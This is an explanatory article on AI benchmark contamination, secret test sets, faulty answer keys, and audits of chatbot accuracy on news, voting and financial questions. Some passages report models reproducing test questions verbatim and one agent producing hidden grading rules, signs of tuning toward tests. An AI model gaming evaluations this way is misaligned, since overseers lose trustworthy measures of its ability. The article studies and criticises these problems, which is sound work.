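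Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on the original ones, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original questions tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

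The leading models of the time showed almost no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, a model without a gap may still have seen test questions in training, but this contamination didn't affect its score much.

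### Models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination more directly in four downloadable base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, its options and the correct answer, and none of that text was in the prompt.

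| Share of test questions leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

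Baidu's ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble". This is very hard to explain unless the test was in its training data.

The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. The new scores are better understood as a penalty than as an estimate of ability. On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so it got about 86% of those right. On OpenBookQA, it got about 97% of the unleaked questions right, compared with 98.6% of the whole test. Those figures may overstate ERNIE's ability, because it could remember questions that it didn't write out. The experiment gives very strong evidence of contamination but doesn't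 show how much lower the scores would be without it.

The same paper repeats two tests of agents. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase file names. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Tuning towards a test would produce drops like these, though some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder for anyone.

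The other test looked for hidden marking rules in the models' output. While working on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi-K3.1-Pro produced rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on nine tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. One task asked for a four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A musician might have guessed similar ranges, and a judge model counted the cases, so any one case is weak evidence, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

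### What contamination checks miss

Few developers of closed models let outsiders inspect their training data, so researchers have to infer contamination from behaviour. A common method is to give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) describes false positives, because a model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen, and false negatives, because a short round of further training can hide contamination.

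Results also vary from test to test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Recall tests suggested that models had memorised about 56% of its science and technology questions, about 38 percentage points more than web searches alone would have flagged. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35% of each Korean exam question and found no strong evidence that they had memorised the questions. The models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation.

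### A benchmark that OpenAI abandoned

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that it had helped establish as a standard measure of coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Given only the ID number of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both its description and its fix.

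OpenAI also asked engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of these faults were tests that rejected working programs. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a feature from a later version of the software. The hidden test required this feature, but it was not in the task description. An unfair question can therefore expose contamination, because a model that has memorized the expected answer is much more likely to pass.

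OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of these tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

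### Private halves, new questions and variants

| Design | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions beside public ones | Training on the questions, which shows up as a gap between the two scores | Outsiders can't check the private part, and both parts must be equally hard |
| An outside body runs every test | Companies choosing favourable settings or reporting only their best run | Everyone has to trust that body |
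| Questions written after training ended | Memorised questions and answers | Someone must keep writing them, and each batch may differ in difficulty |
| Rewritten variants | Recall of the exact wording | A change may alter the difficulty, and tuning towards the question type still helps |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions written by nearly 1,000 subject experts, plus a private set for detecting models that have been tuned to the public one. Its report, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), separately lists models released after the questions became public. GPT-5, one of these, scored 25.3%, compared with 8.0% for OpenAI's earlier o1. The public scores can't show how much of that rise came from exposure to the questions rather than progress, but comparing them with scores on the private set could show this.

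Google's FACTS suite includes the private questions in its headline score. The suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), tests factual accuracy from memory, with web search, about images and about supplied documents. The memory test has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions. Kaggle, a data science platform, runs every evaluation, so companies can't choose their own settings. But Google owns Kaggle, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in the original ranking, so rivals have reason to want a more independent evaluator.

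The FACTS score averages the public and private halves, which weakens the protection that private questions provide. A model that had memorised many of the public questions, and got 90% of them right but only 60% of the private ones, would score 75%. Reporting the halves separately would reveal the gap. Even then, a small leak could go unnoticed, because chance alone can produce a gap of about four points between halves of this size when accuracy is around 60%.

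*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, is also designed to cope with a leak. It has a secret test set for the leaderboard, a published validation set and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the test set if it leaks. All 13 models in its trial scored within 0.07 points of their full-benchmark score on the secret set, which makes a large gap between public and secret scores much easier to interpret. Kelly and colleagues likewise published only about a fifth of Humanity's First Exam.

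New questions seem to reduce memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro try to guess a missing wrong option in multiple-choice questions. They succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on older public ones. But new wording doesn't guarantee new content, and a question stays new only until the next round of training. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a benchmark may become partly contaminated within months, so its contamination check includes comparing models with different training cut-off dates. This comparison is hard to interpret because models with later cut-offs are usually better anyway. Daily news questions avoid old material, but they mostly test how well a chatbot finds and uses recent reports.

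### Asking a question gives it away

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so an evaluator has to send the hidden questions to the developer. Zhang and colleagues sent all of GSM1k to several companies. They believed companies didn't usually train on such data, but in case they were wrong, they kept back some other finished problems.

Evaluators can ask for a no-retention agreement, in which the company promises not to store the prompts after answering them. A company that broke this promise would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation, but outsiders have almost no way to check whether the promise has been kept. An agreement for the API may also not apply to the consumer website. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI had technical trouble with OpenAI's API and typed difficult mathematics problems into ChatGPT by hand, according to its *New record on FrontierMath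 Tier 4*. Epoch AI had been keeping 20 of the 48 problems from OpenAI.

Evaluators don't have to send the company the answers to their test questions, which gives some protection, although the company could pay experts to work them out. With downloadable models, evaluators can keep the questions secret too, because they can run the models on their own computers. That isn't possible for most popular chatbots, whose hidden instructions, memory and search exist only on the company's servers.

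### The FrontierMath dispute

Those problems came from FrontierMath, a benchmark that was meant to be secret from the start. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about the funding.

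Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems.

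None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company with the solutions can use them to choose between versions of a model, which rivals without them can't do, and a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule this out.

Later results on held-out problems are reassuring but imprecise. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. Epoch concluded that this showed no sign of overfitting. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the hidden ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Both models did at least twice as well on the hidden problems, so those problems may be easier, which could mask a benefit from OpenAI's access to the others.

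On the rest of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, but the second group had only 53 problems. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the advantage could be zero or quite large.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correcting. An AI-assisted review in 2026 found many more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Anyone who had compared models on the old version had relied on many faulty problems they could not see.

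Publication might have exposed some of these mistakes sooner, though the two coding benchmarks show that it doesn't guarantee this. Outside reviewers could instead check a secret test under a confidentiality agreement, or the owners could set a date for its release. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. By then the test would be of little use for new results, but people could check the old ones.

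Test questions can easily leak when only their text is kept secret. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page hides the questions but shows reference answers and models' replies, and some of the replies restate the question in considerable detail.

### How common faults are

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's instructions, reference answer and marking procedure, then recorded any faults and the files that contained them. It found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

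| Subject | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety | 42.2% |

These rates include ambiguous instructions and missing software as well as wrong answer keys. In mathematics, 65% of the major faults were in the instructions.

The agent made mistakes too. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings from 12 leading benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% figure held everywhere, roughly a fifth of all tasks would have a confirmed major fault. When given records of models attempting the tasks, the agent also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had identified independently. The exact rate of major faults is therefore uncertain, but they are clearly common enough to matter when the best models fail on only a few percent of questions.

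### When 3% of the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct answer, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. System A scores 98% and system B scores 96%. A system that answered every question correctly would score only 97%, because the key would reject its answers to those 30. System A must therefore have given at least ten wrong answers that happened to match the key. The true position could be this:

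| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the key is right | 950 | 960 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong key | 30 | 0 |
| Score | 98% | 96% |
| Correct answers where the key is wrong | 0 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 99% |

This is an extreme case, but it could happen if A had memorised a published key or learned the same misconceptions as the people who wrote it. Given only the two scores, A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 95% to 99% and B's from 93% to 99%, so the test can't show which system is better.

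Errors in the answer key do less damage when the systems never give the same wrong answers as the key. Two systems with true accuracies of 98% and 96% would then score about 95% and 93%, so they would still be ranked correctly. But about 29 of every 49 errors recorded for the better system would be correct answers marked wrong.

Reviewers can find many wrong answer keys by checking questions on which several strong models give the same answer, but it differs from the key. But if they check only those questions, nearly every correction will raise the models' scores. They also need to check a random sample of answers marked correct, because a wrong key or a weak test may have hidden an error.

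### Held-out conversations

A secret set of open-ended conversations would need a description of each simulated user as well as an opening question. For a conversation about housing benefit, the description would cover who the user is, what they want, which facts they mention at first and which they reveal only if asked. The set would also need rules for the simulated user's replies, the official sources with their dates, a rubric that separates a harmless omission from advice that could lead to someone losing their home, and some human-marked replies for checking the judge model.

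The FACTS image test has 811 private questions, each with a human-written list of essential facts. A reply must cover those facts without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. However, each test is a single question and reply, not a conversation.

Hidden conversations would probably not stay secret as long as short questions. Each test sends the developer several messages, and a chatbot that asks good questions will draw out the details the evaluator wanted to hide. The rubric can stay secret for longer, but developers may guess parts of it from published scores and examples.

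Test questions also go out of date, even if nobody leaks them. Benefit rates change, a new law makes last year's advice wrong, and people start sending photographs of letters instead of describing them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a score is depends partly on the test's age and exposure. Evaluators could replace a third of the conversations each year and publish the retired ones for outside checking. Running the same chatbot version on the old and new conversations would help show whether a change in scores came from the chatbot or the test.

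## Error audits of the chatbots people use

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, several groups audited chatbots' answers to questions about American elections. One reported factual errors in 0% of answers, and another reported failures in 90%. Both figures can be right, because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

### How to carry out an audit

Suppose a consumer charity wants to know how often chatbots mislead British shoppers about faulty goods. It first has to decide which questions the result will cover. Last year's enquiries to its helpline would be a good source, because real shoppers asked them in their own words. Staff then draw 400 at random and remove personal details. Picking the most interesting enquiries would give them too many hard cases. They can include extra questions about rare but dangerous problems, such as faulty gas heaters,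 if they give each of those less weight when calculating the overall rate.

Before testing any chatbot, the staff use the law and official guidance to write a dated reference answer to each question. They also set the error types and severity scale at this stage, so that nobody can change them after seeing which company did badly.

Auditors collect the answers under the same conditions as an ordinary shopper, using the free product, a British location and a new conversation for each question. For every answer, they record the details a careful user would log and save copies of the cited pages, because those pages may change before anyone checks them.

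A colleague removes the product names and gives all the answers the same layout, so reviewers can't easily tell which chatbot wrote which answer. Two people who know consumer law mark every answer separately, and a third settles their disagreements. The charity keeps the first two sets of marks so it can report how much more the reviewers agreed than they would have by chance.

If 48 of a chatbot's 400 answers contain a significant or severe error, its error rate is 12%, with a Wilson interval of 9.2% to 15.6%. If eight of the answers contain a severe error, its severe error rate is 2%, with an interval of 1.0% to 3.9%. Before publishing, the charity sends each company its chatbot's answers and the reviewers' marks. If a company shows that a reference answer is wrong, the charity corrects it for every chatbot. The charity shouldn't drop a question merely because a company's chatbot did badly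 on it.

### Types and severity of error

One of the charity's questions might come from a woman whose new kettle broke after three weeks. In the UK, she can reject faulty goods and get a full refund within 30 days. Her chatbot could go wrong in several ways:

| Type of error | What the chatbot might write | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| False rule | The shop can insist on repairing the kettle first | Severe: she may give up her refund |
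| Outdated rule | She must reject it within a "reasonable time", the test before 2015 | Significant: she may miss the 30-day limit |
| Omission | She can have a refund, with no mention of a time limit | Significant: she may wait too long |
| Unsupported source | The right rule, with a link to a page about cancelled holidays | Minor: she can't check the answer |

An error's severity depends on what could happen to someone who follows the advice. Omitting a deadline may therefore be worse than misstating when Parliament passed the law. Reasonable people will disagree about which errors are "minor" and which are "significant", so publishing a count for each error type and severity level is more useful than publishing a single total.

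### The broadcasters' news audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers about news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the answers in late May and early June 2025.

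All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, which the project team chose from questions audiences had asked. Broadcasters could also add questions of local interest, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The headline figures use only the 2,709 marked answers to core questions, so that every broadcaster's results are based on the same questions.

Journalists marked each answer on five criteria: accuracy, including that of quotations; sourcing; whether it separated opinion from fact; whether it added a slant the source didn't have; and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. They could rate each criterion "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The team left out refusals, failed attempts and answers nobody was available to mark. These made up only 51 of a possible 2,760 answers, so leaving them out could have changed the headline figure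 by about one point at most.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Across all four chatbots, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem and 14% lacked important context. The categories overlap because one answer can fail on several criteria. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as news and altered a quotation from it. It also linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. This answer counts once toward the 45%, as does an answer with only one significant fault.

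Gemini raised the average considerably, and the rate for the other three chatbots together was about 34%. The prompts may also have contributed to the sourcing problems. Each began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few people make when they ask for news, and a chatbot that couldn't find a suitable article from the named broadcaster might have cited an unsuitable one.

The choice of questions mattered as much as the choice of chatbot. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of questions could have changed the 45% result by much more than the textbook margin of error of about two points. That margin assumes 2,709 independent answers, but these were answers to only 30 questions.

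The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. They compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The journalists who graded the answers were often checking them against their own employer's reporting. This made them well placed to spot a changed quotation, but they may have judged one more harshly than an ordinary reader would.

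### Same-day news with one right answer

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues spent 14 days in February 2026 collecting the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and the French-language service for Africa. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash used the articles to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service, 2,100 in all, with five options each. A typical question asked for one detail, such as the city that would host the next round of peace talks or the time of a car crash in Kanpur. The wrong options were plausible and close to the right answer.

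Six models answered every question with web search on:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The average was 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written, and the researchers warn against reading much into its lead of less than one point. They describe the systems as production configurations but list API identifiers for them, so the consumer websites might have done somewhat better or worse.

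Suzgun and colleagues tested how much the answer options helped by asking six chatbots one day's questions in April with and without the options. When the chatbots had to write their own answers, the best ones scored 11% to 13% lower, and all six scored 16% to 17% lower on average. If the February scores had fallen by as much, average accuracy would have been in the low 70s.

Blind guessing explains little of this gap. A model that could answer 85% of the questions without options and guessed the rest from five options would score 88%, a gain of three points. But the options also indicate what kind of detail to look for and let a model rule out implausible answers. With web search turned off, models scored between 51% and 61%, far above the 20% expected from guessing, even though the articles were published after their training ended. Some of those points probably came from questions about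 older background facts, such as when a district of Ankara became separate from its neighbour.

More than 70% of errors happened because the model found the wrong source or no relevant source. When it found the right article, it usually gave the right answer. This suggests that better search would help these models more than better reasoning.

Search also seems to explain the lower accuracy in Hindi, which was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other BBC services. The models wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, nine of the ten most-cited websites across the whole study were mainly in English, though only one of the six BBC services is in English.

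English-language sources may report different details from the Hindi article, since early reports of a crash or an earthquake often disagree. The answer key came from that one article, so a model that repeated another outlet's figure for the same event would be marked down even if nobody yet knew which figure was right. Some of the errors may therefore be disagreements between sources. These are less alarming than invented details, but they are still a problem for a reader who wants the local account.

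The researchers also altered facts within questions, as a user might by misremembering a story. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions then scored between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. How much this matters depends on how often real questions contain such mistakes. A model that gets 95% of ordinary questions right and 40% of those with a false premise would have an overall accuracy of about 92% if one question in 20 had a false premise, and about 81% if one in four did.

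### Why the two news audits can both be right

A headline of 45% faulty and a headline of 88% correct look contradictory, but they answer different questions:

| | EBU | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | May and June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Task | Write an answer with sources | Choose one of five options |
| Typical question | "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" | Where did an event take place? |
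| Counted as a failure | A significant fault on any of five criteria | The wrong option |
| Result | 45% | 11.9% |

A chatbot could pass one audit and fail the other on the same fact. If it gives the right death toll for an earthquake but links to an article that doesn't mention it, it would get full marks on the BBC-based multiple-choice test, but under the broadcasters' rules it would have a sourcing problem, possibly a significant one. A chatbot also has many more chances to make a mistake in a long answer than in choosing between five options.

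The closest comparison is between the broadcasters' 20% figure for accuracy problems and the error rate when models had to write their own answers, which was probably between 25% and 30%. These figures are fairly close, partly by coincidence. The later models were better but were asked for more obscure details, and the two differences may have roughly cancelled out.

### Ten weeks of the same questions

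Neither news audit shows whether a chatbot will give the same answer from one day to the next. For its October 2026 benchmark, Full Fact tested this by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It marked the answers on factuality, timeliness, consistency, transparency (whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty) and civic responsibility (whether it is balanced on contested subjects and avoids spreading misinformation).

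Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the most sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In one case, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day can help separate causes of error that a single test would mix up. If the chatbot is wrong for 30 days and then right for 40, the company has probably changed the product or a website has updated the fact. If it switches back and forth, the cause is more likely to be chance in how the model writes or searches, and a user who gets the right answer has been lucky.

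Asking the same 22 questions for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but it wouldn't widen the range of subjects. The audit is therefore much better evidence of how stable those answers are than of how well chatbots answer questions about British public information as a whole.

### Four audits of voting questions

Voting rules are a good subject for audits because official answers exist, mistakes can make someone lose their vote, and the rules change often. The rules also differ between states, so the choice of questions matters.

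The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tested six models in June 2026 and described the test in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). For each of ten states, ISD asked every model 15 ordinary questions and five based on false or misleading claims. It asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Seven of the ordinary questions were the same in every state, and current and former election officials helped check that they reflected what voters ask.

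For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts made the decisions. Analysts later re-marked 300 answers to check consistency, but the methodology section doesn't give the level of agreement. If the analysts relied on the model's flags, they may have overlooked errors it missed.

In English, 29% of the ordinary answers were flawed. About 16% were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. The report says the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in all, could meaningfully mislead a voter. But its coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so the share of potentially harmful answers could be well above 12%.

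The choice of states also raised the error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues picked several of the states because their rules had recently changed or were being challenged in court, and they warn that the result is not an estimate for the whole country. Arizona, for example, gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature that doesn't match. Every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days in at least one language.

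The wording of a question affected the answers even when the underlying rule was the same. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When models were asked about this directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. Voters who didn't know to ask about the check would probably not have learned of it, and an audit that used only direct questions would have missed this problem.

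The models did much better with questions built on false claims. They rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in four of 300. Many of these claims concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already investigated, so the rate may be lower for new rumours. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a NewsGuard test from August 2025 in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. The two results come from different years, products and sets of claims, so they don't show that chatbots improved by that much.

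A second group, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them word for word to seven AI products (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). By late October, it had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, the figure NPR reported on 2 November. In 5.9% of the sample, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all subjects, including candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

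The 13.9% is close to ISD's 12%, but again this is partly luck, because ISD looked for difficult states and counted an error anywhere in the answer, while IFPG used popular questions and a different set of products. In both audits, accuracy varied greatly between products. In IFPG's sample, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In ISD's, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. An average that counts every product equally therefore describes few users' experience, especially since far more Americans use ChatGPT than any other chatbot.

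Both groups also found that chatbots did worse in Spanish than in English. In ISD's audit, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out. In IFPG's audit, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, versus 14% of the same questions in English. An audit that counted only false statements would miss much of the gap in both cases.

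States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports the lowest error rate of all. In September and October 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of 402 answers did. When the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, it left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. The audit recorded these lists as incomplete rather than inaccurate because every name on them was real.

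Part of the fall to 0% may have come from changes in what the researchers tested. The first round covered six states and the second only three. During the second round, Google also began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. All 79 answers collected through one type of account were such lists, which had no sentences that could be false. Without them, at most 323 answers remain, so by the rule of three the error rate could still have been as high as about 0.9%, even if the answers were independent.

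*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36% had a factual error. So more than half of the election answers must have failed only on bias or choice of sources, which are much harder to judge than dates.

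| Audit | Broader measure of failure | Narrower measure of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Accuracy, bias or sources: 90% | Factual error: 36% |
| ISD, English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate: 29% | Outdated or inaccurate: 12% |
| IFPG, October sample | Outdated or inaccurate: 13.9% | Could mislead a voter: 5.9% |
| States United, early 2026 | Incomplete list for governor, ChatGPT: 88.9% | Factual error: 0% |

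Both results in each pair come from the same audit, so the definition of failure alone can change a result by a factor of two or more. Even the narrower measures don't all count the same errors. For example, a wrong date for a candidate's first election is a factual error but wouldn't mislead anyone about how to vote.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that IFPG did part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, adds that IFPG had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar. The objection is reasonable in principle and also applies to ISD's audit, which used an API for every model except Meta's. IFPG could settle the objection to its own research by publishing both sets of answers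 for others to mark.

OpenAI's complaint was about a separate NPR experiment, in which reporters posed as voters with different views and told five chatbots they were in a hurry. Four of the five then offered lists of candidates. OpenAI said this wasn't how most people use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often it happens, but a company whose chatbot is supposed never to recommend candidates still has a fault to fix. Anthropic reported that in one week in September, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. No outsider could have worked that out, and audits usually lack figures on how common such questions are.

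In response to Forum AI's audit, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the data behind the report, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If Anthropic had received the questions, answers and marks before publication, it could have disputed particular judgements, and readers could have weighed its reply.

### Why 57% of financial answers failed

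In September 2026 the British company Saturn published an audit of chatbots' financial advice. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. The questions covered subjects such as pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax. Averaged over the 17 models still in use, 57% of answers failed.

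Saturn passed an answer only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This is a demanding standard for long answers. A chatbot that included each required item with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of the time on answers that needed ten items, which matches the average pass rate in the audit.

The breakdown of failures supports this explanation. About 18% of failures lacked a figure, limit or deadline, another 37% were incomplete in other ways, 6.1% contained invented rules, 2.3% gave outdated guidance, and the rest fell into other categories. Of all answers, roughly 32% were incomplete, 3.5% contained an invented rule and 1.3% were outdated. "Wrong 57% of the time" is therefore a misleading summary, though some of the omissions could be expensive. Someone who learns how much they can pay into a pension, but not that the allowance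 shrinks once they start drawing from it, may get an unexpected tax bill.

The models passed 54% of the time on easy questions about general financial knowledge, but only 12% on hard ones that combined several tax rules with exact figures, so a different mix of questions would have changed the overall failure rate. The consumer organisation Which? tested five free AI tools on 15 common money questions chosen from search trends. Search trends are a better guide to what people ask, but 15 questions are too few for a precise error rate.

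Saturn, which published *Artificial Authority* (2026) on its website, sells AI software to financial advisers, so it may gain if people decide that ordinary chatbots are unsafe for this work. It also knows the subject well, and its finding that free models failed more often than paid ones (63% against 49%) is plausible. Independent advisers could check the results by re-marking a random sample of the answers, using both Saturn's all-or-nothing rule and a simpler test of whether a client who followed the answer would lose money.

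### Unsupported claims in medicine

Peer-reviewed research in medicine has examined the narrower question of whether the sources a model cites support what it writes. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature Communications* study by Wu and colleagues in which 30% to 50% of individual statements may have lacked adequate support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

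An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, as with the faulty citations in HalluHard. These rates are therefore more like the broadcasters' 31% for sourcing than a rate of dangerous medical advice. To measure dangerous advice, doctors would have to judge each answer by its likely effect on a patient.

### Interests, openness and cost

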